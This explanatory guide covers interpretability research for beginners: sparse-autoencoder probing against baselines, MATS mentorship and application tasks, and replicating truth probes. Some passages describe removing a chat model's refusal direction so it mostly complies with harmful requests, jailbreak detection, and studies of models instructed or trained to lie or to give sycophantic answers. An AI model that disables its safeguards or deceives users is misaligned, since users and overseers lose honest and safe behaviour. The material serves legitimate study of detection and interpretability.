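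The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. When all the classifiers read only the last token, SAEs beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the tasks. Letting the SAE classifier use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still reading one token. Once they included a probe that could also draw on the whole text, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline.

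Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful user requests. They reported in 2025 that an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that were not in its training data. No single latent could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on these jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool.

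SAEs also did worse than other methods at unlearning and steering. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an attempt to suppress a model's knowledge of bioweapons by holding related latents at fixed values, which worked less well than simpler unlearning methods. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, fine-tuning and asking the model to mention a concept both beat SAEs.

The best recent result in favour of SAEs concerns steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench had used badly labelled latents. They matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each latent. Steering then came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting. They also kept only the 50 best matches, so they mostly tested concepts that had a good latent. A particular concept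 that someone needs to steer towards may not have one. Still, the result suggests that poor labels caused part of the earlier failure. The pair first developed their code on a consumer graphics card.

### Finding concepts nobody had thought to look for

In all of these tests, the researchers named the concept first and then measured how well an SAE could detect, remove or add it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept matters. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts to sort through.

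Their main example uses news headlines and a measure of how many readers each attracted. The researchers trained an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and people rated them as more helpful. Others have used the same approach to compare two versions of a language model. One comparison found that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, a difference few people would have thought to test.

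An unreliable latent is less of a problem here. Once the researcher has got the idea of "surprise" from it, they can label headlines for surprise directly, without the latent. The hypothesis can still be true even if the latent missed half of the surprising headlines, and if the latent's label was wrong, the new labels will probably show that.

The advantage of SAEs over simpler methods may be smaller than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without the SAE. But a probe gives only one direction, which may mix several clues that an SAE can list separately. Smith and colleagues also found SAEs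 helpful for spotting accidental differences between datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Language models have improved a lot since these comparisons, so asking one to read the data is now a stronger baseline.

### Nanda's argument about fads

In September 2025, Neel Nanda wrote that interpretability's fad for incremental SAE research was nearing its end. He used "fad" to mean a line of work that is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into its limits and loses most of its researchers. Newcomers are especially likely to join a fad too late, because they learn the field from papers written while the fad was at its height.

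Nanda gave two earlier examples. One was the study of toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on how a small network learns modular addition. This research showed that such models are sometimes interpretable, but he doubted that more detailed findings would carry over to real language models. The other was the search for circuits of attention heads and layers. Researchers could find the parts of a model responsible for a task, but the parts often had no clear meaning individually, so it was unclear what to do next.

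Nanda objected to SAE papers that made small design improvements, showed for the first time that SAEs could be applied to something, or picked a task just to see what SAEs did on it. He had worked on some of these papers himself. He thought they were reasonable when SAEs might still have transformed the field and each paper taught people something new, but he believed that period had passed.

He still encouraged several kinds of SAE work. Researchers could try substantially different ways of breaking activations into parts, target a known flaw, or trace how latents affect one another as a model produces an answer. They could also use SAEs as one tool in a larger investigation, or as a baseline, particularly when they didn't know what they were looking for.

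The evidence supports Nanda on papers that merely apply SAEs to a new task, since so many early successes disappeared when someone tried a better baseline. It supports him less clearly on small design changes. Smith and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs, which Nanda also recommends, as a fairly incremental change to the loss, but one that seems to have reduced absorption a lot. The change was worthwhile because it addressed a specific fault, and a beginner can apply that standard without predicting what will be fashionable.

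Nanda also told beginners not to worry about novelty in their first projects, which he suggested should be disposable and last one to five days. For those projects, it hardly matters whether a topic is still fashionable. An older topic even has advantages, because it comes with working software, tutorials and published accounts of other people's mistakes. Fashion matters more when a student wants to spend months on a project or show the result to a mentor, who may have seen dozens like it. Even in a disposable project, though, a beginner shouldn't copy weak research questions that seem normal only because the topic was popular.

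### Two ways to propose the project

Suppose a student proposes to find out "what happens if we apply an SAE to medical advice". Some of the SAE's 16,384 latents will fire, and a few will have labels that mention doctors or doses. Finding no such labels would also answer the question. Since no result could count against the idea, the student will learn very little about whether the SAE was useful.

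A better proposal is to test whether a particular latent detects medical advice better than a probe trained on 200 labelled sentences. The student chooses the latent from its label and top examples, then uses the 200 sentences to train the probe and to set the activation above which the latent counts as firing. Both then classify 500 new sentences. Suppose the latent classifies 430 correctly and the probe 455. They disagree on 65 sentences, and the latent is right on 20 of these and the probe on 45. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time, so the student can conclude that the latent is worse than the probe on sentences like these.

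Two easily missed mistakes would bias this comparison in the SAE's favour. The first is choosing the latent by its score on the 500 test sentences, since a few of the 16,384 latents will do well by luck. The second is using the latent's highest activation anywhere in the sentence but giving the probe only the last token, which briefly made SAEs look good in the 113-task study.

That study also suggests that the probe will do better, which is fine for practice. To learn something less predictable, the student could train probes on 2, 10, 50 and 200 sentences and see how many the probe needs to beat a latent chosen by its label alone, with a fixed cut-off of zero. If ten sentences are enough, the SAE saves almost no work, but if it takes 150, the latent could save someone an afternoon of labelling.

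A search for unknown concepts can also be designed so that it can fail. The student could collect answers to the same 1,000 questions from two versions of a small model. The student then uses half of the questions to find ten latents that fire more often on one version's answers, and turns each into a plain claim, such as "the newer version gives more warnings". A language model reads a sample of the same answers and proposes ten more claims. Another model checks all 20 claims on the other half, without seeing which version wrote which answer. If the latents lead to no confirmed difference that the language model's claims missed, the SAE has added nothing.

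## A twelve-hour research task set by a MATS mentor

A proposal that could fail may still not be worth the time, and beginners are poor at judging whether it is. Many look for a mentor to help them choose. Neel Nanda asks everyone who wants to work with him to do a small research project first, so he has explained in unusual detail how he steers people.

He takes on students through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project with a mentor. For the round that starts in January 2027, they get housing, meals, travel, a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical projects, up to $16,000 a month for compute. MATS has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. It planned its largest round, in summer 2026, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *Stream–applicant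 matching*, an unsigned analysis of that round, puts applicants at about 2,200, so roughly one in 18 got an offer.

### The task

In the round that closed in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary, and general study beforehand didn't count towards the limit. About 32 applicants went on to a paid five-week online exploration phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects continued to twelve weeks of supervised work in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper and met Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

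According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), the next round kept the same structure and numbers. Its supervised phase ran from June to August 2026.

The rest of MATS changed more. In summer 2026, MATS began to review applications centrally instead of having each mentor's group review its own. By the autumn, applicants for empirical research had to take one or two standard tests, of coding and "research taste", before they could apply to particular mentors. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an earlier version of the taste test, in which about 394 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Nanda's task is harder in one respect, because applicants have to find the direction themselves.

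### How the rules steer the choice

Twelve hours is too short for a large training run. Korznikov and colleagues needed about that long to train one sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. An applicant could leave the training running overnight, but a bug discovered in the morning would mean another night of training. It is much safer to use existing models and data, and to make a claim that can be checked with a few short experiments.

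Nanda's criteria encourage similar choices. He wants to learn something from an application, which usually requires the applicant to state a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. He prefers a carefully analysed negative result to a weakly supported positive one. An applicant is therefore better off choosing a question whose answer will be informative whether or not the hypothesis holds, even if the question sounds less impressive.

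He also supplied a long list of suggested problems. Applicants could choose anything, but he said he would be more excited about topics that matched his interests, which gave anyone who wanted a place a reason to choose those. By then he was pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models and preferred to study their high-level behaviour or put interpretability to practical use. Following his preferences does little harm in a first project, since someone experienced has already filtered the list, but it makes a topic's popularity among applicants weak evidence of its importance.

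The central review in summer 2026 rewarded a match with mentors' interests more explicitly. According to *Stream–applicant matching*, research skills made up half of an empirical applicant's score. MATS left that half unchanged if the applicant's experience matched the groups they applied to, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone who scored 8 for research skills in a distant field would therefore get 4.8, less than someone who scored 5 in a matching field. An applicant to an earlier round reached a similar conclusion in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. The interviewers were most interested in two projects close to their own work, and asked little about software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception.

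### An example: twelve hours on refusal

One of Nanda's suggested starter projects extends work by MATS fellows he supervised. They found that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, and that the model mostly complies once they remove that direction. Repeating this on a new model is easy because the test requests already exist, but applying the method to a new concept is harder because the student has to write new ones.

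A twelve-hour project could sit between the two. Chat models also decline requests that they cannot fulfil, such as a request for today's weather. Does the same direction produce those refusals too? An applicant might plan the first ten hours like this and keep the last two for writing:

| Hours | Work | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Find the direction in a small chat model, remove it, and count refusals on 100 new harmful requests | Refusals hardly fall: look for a bug or try another model |
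| 4–5 | Write 100 harmless requests that the model can't fulfil | The model declines fewer than half: choose another kind of refusal |
| 6–8 | Remove the direction and count refusals on the new requests, then repeat with ten random directions | Random directions work as well: the removal is probably just damaging the model |
| 9–10 | Read 30 answers picked at random and look for other explanations | Many answers are nonsense: stop counting them as compliance |

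Suppose removing the direction cuts refusals of harmful requests from 92% to 11%, but refusals of impossible requests only from 85% to 80%. The direction then seems to represent harm rather than declining in general. If both rates drop sharply and the model starts answering impossible requests, for example by inventing weather forecasts, the direction is closer to "decline this request". Either result would be worth reporting, and the applicant can write down a prediction before hour six.

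### From a month of basics to two-week sprints

Nanda's wider guide for newcomers, from September 2025, has three stages. A beginner first spends at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, on the basics: coding a small transformer, learning the main techniques and doing selected ARENA exercises. They then spend two to four weeks on disposable projects of one to five days each, taking at least an hour after each one to review what went wrong. After that, they work in sprints of one to two weeks, moving on to something else after each sprint unless the project is going very well.

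The order depends on how quickly a student can learn each skill from feedback. A bug in an experiment may show up within minutes, while finding out whether the experiment was the right one to run next can take weeks. Learning to come up with good problems takes many months, because a student has to finish several projects to find out which ideas were good. A student who does three-day projects sees six or seven results in a month, compared with four in a year for one who starts with three-month projects.

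*TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, defines taste as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions. It separates strategic taste, choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, choosing how to work on it. A beginner can practise tactical taste on somebody else's problem, so Nanda tells beginners to get their problems from a mentor or by extending a paper. He suggests, for example, replicating a probe for true statements or finding a secret word that someone has trained into a model. He also warns that novices often become confident in their own ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones.

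Research taste does seem to develop slowly, even with a mentor. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows estimated that they had improved by an average of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste, each on a ten-point scale. These are self-ratings and the gaps are small, but they fit Nanda's account.

He suggests a few exercises to speed this up, which he credits to Chris Olah. Before each meeting, a student can write down what they expect the mentor to say, then ask about any surprises. A student without a mentor can read a paper's introduction and predict the methods and main results before reading on.

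### When to stop

For a small project, Nanda advises changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it's fine to choose another problem after two or three dead ends. For longer projects, he suggests trying another approach after five hours without learning anything and considering dropping the project after two days. Before running any experiment that takes more than half an hour, the student should think about whether a faster one would do.

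These rules are only useful if the student is strict about what counts as learning. Finding that removing the direction at layer 5 does nothing counts, because it rules something out, but a third failed attempt to install a library doesn't. A student can also follow the hourly rules and keep producing answers nobody needs, which is one reason to have the review at the end of each sprint. Nanda also warns that people who switch constantly never learn how to get unstuck.

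The mentor tells beginners to avoid papers with very technical methods and projects that need a lot of compute, such as training cross-layer transcoders (networks that imitate several MLP blocks together). Slow experiments give a student few attempts, and a complicated method has many parts that can fail, so a novice will struggle to work out which one did. One reader of the guide agreed but pointed out that employers value experience with large training runs. That is a good reason to learn to do them eventually, preferably somewhere with a colleague who has done it before.

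Advice from inside the programme can seem to contradict Nanda's. In *MATS 9 Retrospective & Advice*, beyarkay (2026) tells fellows to use more compute, and recalls repeatedly finding that a strategy that had seemed good enough wasn't. But fellows have a compute budget. At the price Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give in *TasteVal*, $2.50 an hour for an H100 (a data-centre graphics card), $16,000 a month would keep almost nine cards running day and night. A student paying for a single card is better off following Nanda's advice.

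### What other mentors look for

Arthur Conmy, a former student of Nanda's who now mentors at MATS, largely shares this approach. He wants people who work quickly and have some sense of what to do next, but he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. He also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take, so a good sprint project can lead to a mentor other than Nanda.

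A large group of mentors that MATS calls the "megastream" gives fellows more choice. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere present projects they would like to see done, and fellows spend about a week trying some before they state their preferences. The fellows still borrow their problems, as Nanda recommends, but from many people instead of one, which is probably better for a beginner.

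Other mentors need skills that a twelve-hour experiment would barely test. The Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a systematic, mathematical way to explain what neural networks do, wants people with a strong maths background. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI system, wants philosophical as well as mathematical ability, because someone with only the maths may struggle to tell which theorems are useful. He aims to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week. A rule about learning something every two hours makes little sense for work in which understanding one proof can take days.

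There is also an argument for longer projects. The MATS Residency, a newer programme, supports researchers for 6 to 24 months because foundational problems often take years. People who always move on after two weeks will never solve such problems. Nanda allows long projects only once a sprint has gone very well, but some important problems may show no progress in the first two weeks.

Nanda chooses his own research differently from how he tells beginners to choose theirs. In his description for summer 2026, he starts with importance. He identifies what stands in the way of a good outcome by the time AI reaches human level, then picks the parts that researchers can study in today's models. Beginners can ignore importance at first because their projects are for practice, but they may get used to choosing whatever is quick. Someone who has finished five small projects should probably choose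 the sixth by importance.

### The limits of one mentor's taste

Experienced researchers often disagree about which projects are good. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, three for each of 45 motivating questions. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals in pairs did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident.

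Mentors may agree more than this in practice. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been similar in quality, and the first round of scoring allowed about six minutes for each. Agreement rose to around 80% when a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. So a mentor is probably quite good at warning a student off a bad project, but another mentor might well choose differently between two decent ones.

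Students can also pick up a mentor's preferences without the reasons behind them. When Baig and colleagues showed AI models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often just checked which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student who notices that a mentor dislikes sparse autoencoders could likewise judge projects by whether they use them, and wouldn't know how to judge them when the mentor changed his mind, as Nanda has done more than once. Asking "what would make you like this project?" reveals more of the mentor's reasons than asking for a score.

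The success of Nanda's fellows is weak evidence for any of this advice. He reports that his typical fellow publishes at least one paper at a top conference, and that five of the eight in one round had little interpretability experience when they started. But he had already selected those eight twice, first on their applications and then on their sprints, so they might have done well under many kinds of guidance. The results of the people he turned down after the exploration phase are more informative. In the same round, eight to ten of them wrote papers based on their sprint projects with his help. He offers only anecdotes about the people whose applications he rejected at the start, for example that some enjoyed the task so much they decided on a research career.

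Alumni can be wrong even about their own cohort. beyarkay first wrote that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, but added a correction after talking to more fellows, most of whom disagreed.

### Whether an AI model can stand in for the mentor

Coding agents let people do much more in twelve hours. The human experts in *TasteVal* described each experiment in words, and an agent wrote all the experiment code, ran it and reported back. A beginner can work the same way, which leaves more time for deciding what to do. Nanda let applicants use AI for anything, as long as they took responsibility for the quality. (The general MATS application is stricter and bans AI-written text unless a particular test allows it.) A beginner might also ask the model which project to choose.

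Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* to test this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%.

Even 60% may overstate Fable 5's ability, because if 19 people judged all 92 pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and improved similarly in a second version of the test, so its score is probably not all luck.

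Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, and too little to whether the research was any good. A student who asks a model "which of these is the better way to study refusal?" makes that error more likely. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, but that is only about three pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points, so a student should ask in both orders.

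One commenter on the *TASTE* announcement doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The labels are also only opinions, since nobody carried out the projects. Baig and colleagues compared the models with experienced researchers and did not test beginners, who might do no better than Fable 5.

Other tests suggest that models have similar weaknesses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often found the directions a field later pursued, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI ones lower, especially on their chances of success, which suggests that the problem isn't just a failure to predict research fashions. Ideas that no human paper shared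 did worst. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51% when choosing between ways to continue a research task.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and there is a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. They compared models with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods for ten safety failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods significantly reduced these failures and also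 worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original.

A search for a feature usually has no clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, an earlier model's efficiency (Opus 5.0) fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A student who leaves the checking to such a model could easily end up with a neuron that only seems to mean one thing.

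In one version of their experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between its own experiments. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it searched the literature much more widely. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, though the confidence interval includes no improvement. Nanda recommends such predictions and stopping conditions to people too. The wider reading slightly supports the view that he sends beginners into experiments too soon.

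For now, a beginner without a mentor should get the problem from a person and use a language model for most of the later steps: finding earlier work, listing ways the idea could be wrong, suggesting controls and writing code. Nanda advises telling the model that somebody else wrote the plan, because models' feedback on users' own work tends to be too gentle. If two extensions of a paper look equally good, the beginner can email its first author to ask which one they would try. The first author is likely to have more time than a famous co-author.

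## Repeating and extending a published truth probe

A beginner without a mentor can also start from a published paper by repeating its experiment, checking that the results match, and then changing one thing. Common choices include the refusal-direction paper and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Nanda suggests repeating the truth probes on a newer model and then looking for cases where they fail. McDougall's exercises on linear probes also use *The Geometry of Truth*, so a student who gets stuck can compare their code with a solution.

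In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give one reason why a model trained to predict text might represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, telling true from false helps to predict the words that follow. A one-layer toy model trained on data like this first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly.

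### The original study

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that were simple, uncontroversial and almost certainly familiar to the models. About 1,500 of the statements place a city in a country ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), 354 translate a Spanish word, and nearly 4,000 compare two numbers written as words, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets contain statements with "not" inserted, or two city statements joined with "and" or "or".

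A program can generate most of these statements from a list, but small choices matter. For each false city statement, Marks and Tegmark picked a wrong country at random, weighted by how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by learning that statements ending in "China" were usually true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, also went through the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous words.

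In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark used the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find where a model might store truth, they gave it some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then patched in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city name, at the end of the statement, or at the last position, where the model is about to answer. They chose the end of the statement because by then the model has read the whole claim but has not started on an answer. They took activations from the full stop rather than the last word because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, regardless of truth.

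### The probe as a recipe

The method uses the same subtraction as the happiness exercise:

1. Run each statement through the model on its own, and save the residual stream at the final full stop in one layer.
2. Average the vectors for the true statements (μ₊) and for the false ones (μ₋), and subtract: θ = μ₊ − μ₋.
3. Score a new statement with activations *r* by computing θ · *r*. Call it true if the score is above a cut-off, such as the score of the point midway between the two averages.
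4. Repeat the second step with a whole topic left out, and test the probe on that topic.

Suppose each statement's activations are just two numbers. Two true statements, about Paris and Tokyo, give (5, 3) and (3, 5), so μ₊ = (4, 4). Two false ones give (1, 1) and (3, −1), so μ₋ = (2, 0). Then θ = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 4). The midpoint is (3, 2), and the cut-off is 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14. A new statement, "Cairo is in Egypt", has activations (3.5, 3) and scores 2 × 3.5 + 4 × 3 = 19. This is above the cut-off, so the probe correctly classifies it as true.

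Negation can make this probe fail completely. Suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks how closely the model associates the city with the country. The two rise and fall together for plain statements but move in opposite directions for negated ones, because "Cairo is not in Egypt" is false and still mentions a closely associated pair. If negated statements average (4, 0) when true and (2, 4) when false, adding equal numbers of them to the training data changes the averages to μ₊ = (4, 2) and μ₋ = (2, 2). This gives θ = (2, 0) and a cut-off of 6.

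| New statement | Activations | Trained on plain statements (cut-off 14) | Trained on both (cut-off 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo is in Egypt | (3.5, 3) | 19, true | 7, true |
| Cairo is in Peru | (2.5, 1) | 9, false | 5, false |
| Cairo is not in Peru | (4, 0) | 8, false (wrong) | 8, true |
| Cairo is not in Egypt | (2, 4) | 20, true (wrong) | 4, false |

Marks and Tegmark suggested "close association" as a feature that could cause this, and found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two datasets share almost no words, so this is the study's best evidence that the probes found something general. Transfer was weaker in the smallest model.

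They also added θ to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answer moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it labels a true one, or the reverse. With θ computed from plain and negated city statements, they steered the 13-billion-parameter model's answers about Spanish words and got 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, gave 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the Spanish statements about as well. Logistic regression fits the best boundary between the groups, and will tilt its direction to avoid interference from other features. A beginner should therefore start with the subtraction, which also has nothing to tune.

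### What else the direction could be

Negation has caused the most trouble for truth probes. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when the statement contains "not". The vector (2, 4) in the example is such a mixture. When trained on affirmative and negated statements from several topics, the difference-of-means probe correctly labelled 92% of statements on topics left out of training, and logistic regression labelled 95%.

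The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports results for probes trained at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On plain city statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 mistook nearly all true statements for false and false for true, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. A student who picks the earliest layer with a high score on plain statements would therefore get a probe that fails on negated ones.

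Transfer also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, though the study generously counted any AUC above 0.5 as success. Larger models don't always do better. In the original study, a probe trained on plain city statements labelled 75% of the negated ones correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model, but only 37% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

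A probe may also track how likely the wording is. True translations are nearly always more probable than false ones (truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in Llama 2 70B), but for negated translations the correlation is −0.89. Likewise, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements were the unlikely ones, so likelihood can't explain the truth probes' accuracy.

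The steering results are weaker evidence on this point. The direction for likely text also moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers, by 0.70 and 0.54, more than the direction from the full set of number comparisons did. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain this. All of their steering tests used plain translations, in which likelihood and truth almost coincide, so repeating them on negated translations would be a good small extension.

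Finally, a classifier can sometimes tell true statements from false ones by their wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers that saw only which short runs of letters and words each statement contained. They did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, but reached 97–99% on the number comparisons. A statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier doesn't have to compare the numbers. A probe's 99% score within that dataset is therefore almost no evidence that it detects truth. The transfer result still holds, because the wording classifier got only 49% when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, against 97% for the original probes.

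### Four controls and a significance test

Each of these alternatives calls for a different control. The easiest is to train a probe on shuffled labels. If it scores well above 50% on new statements, the test is flawed, perhaps because the training data contains copies of the test statements. But this control can't detect a probe that tracks association, likelihood or wording, because shuffling destroys those patterns too.

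A word-count classifier shows how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. It takes a few lines of code, needs no language model, and should use the same split between training and test statements as the probe. Keeping whole topics out of the training data makes it harder for a probe to succeed by learning about cities. A random split may put "Cairo is in Egypt" in the training data and "Cairo is in Peru" in the test data.

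The student can then use steering to check whether the direction affects the model's answers. They should test a direction for probable wording as well as the usual random directions, because of the result for likely text. Bao and colleagues also repeated their procedure on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, their probes had an AUC of 1.0 with the original model and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the copy.

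Now suppose the student trains on city statements and tests on 100 statements about chemical elements, half of them true, and the probe gets 62 right. Guessing would get 50 on average, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The result is therefore

(62 − 50) / 5 = 2.4 standard errors above chance

Guessing would do at least this well about 1% of the time, so the probe has probably picked up something. This calculation assumes that the student tested only one probe, once. If the student tried all 40 layers of Llama 2 13B and reported the best, guessing could produce 62 or more up to about a third of the time, though the true figure is lower because neighbouring layers give similar results. The student can avoid this problem by using a separate set of statements to choose the layer.

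A score of 62% also doesn't replicate one of 95%, because a probe that was really 95% accurate would rarely get fewer than 90 out of 100 right. And 50% isn't always the right comparison. Garg's wording classifier got 65% on the Spanish translations, so a probe trained and tested on them would need to do clearly better than that.

### How far the probes transfer

Later studies mostly confirm that the probes work on plain facts, but disagree about what else they work on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of statement, including definitions, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But they almost completely failed (AUC of about 0.55) to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match what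 the user believes.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. A probe's failure to transfer therefore shows that its training data didn't pick out a general truth direction, but the model may still have one. Steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along narrower directions improved them.

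Probes can also transfer poorly to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tried claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUC of only 0.57 on the five-city one. A probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. Adding a question before the statement, asking whether it is correct, also changed the directions substantially.

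Many people want to use truth probes to catch a model lying, which adds another complication. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model has a secret bit and must report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. The true answer and the required answer are always the same in the ally trials, so those trials alone can't show which of the two a probe has learned. Probes trained on both kinds of trial recovered the truth perfectly, but probes trained only on ally trials scored close to zero on the rival trials, as if the truth had vanished from the model. As with "not", the mistake was in the choice of training data.

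*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models. Two of the detectors were probes on activations, which did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on models trained to lie.

The format of a conversation can affect a probe's results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chats. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction still worked on statements in a chat format but that the scores shifted. Both results may hold, because a shift in the scores would make a fixed cut-off less accurate without affecting the AUC. A student should therefore report both accuracy and AUC whenever the format changes.

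### Which extension to choose

Extensions differ in how much the student has to create. The times below are rough guesses for a beginner with working code.

| Extension | Example | What is new | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same statements, new model | City and translation statements on a recent Qwen model | The model and the choice of layer | 1–3 days |
| New statements, same concept | Common misconceptions paired with surprising facts | Writing the statements, checking the labels, repeating the wording control | 1–2 weeks |
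| New concept | Whether a speaker is certain of a claim | All of the above, plus a definition of the concept | Several weeks |

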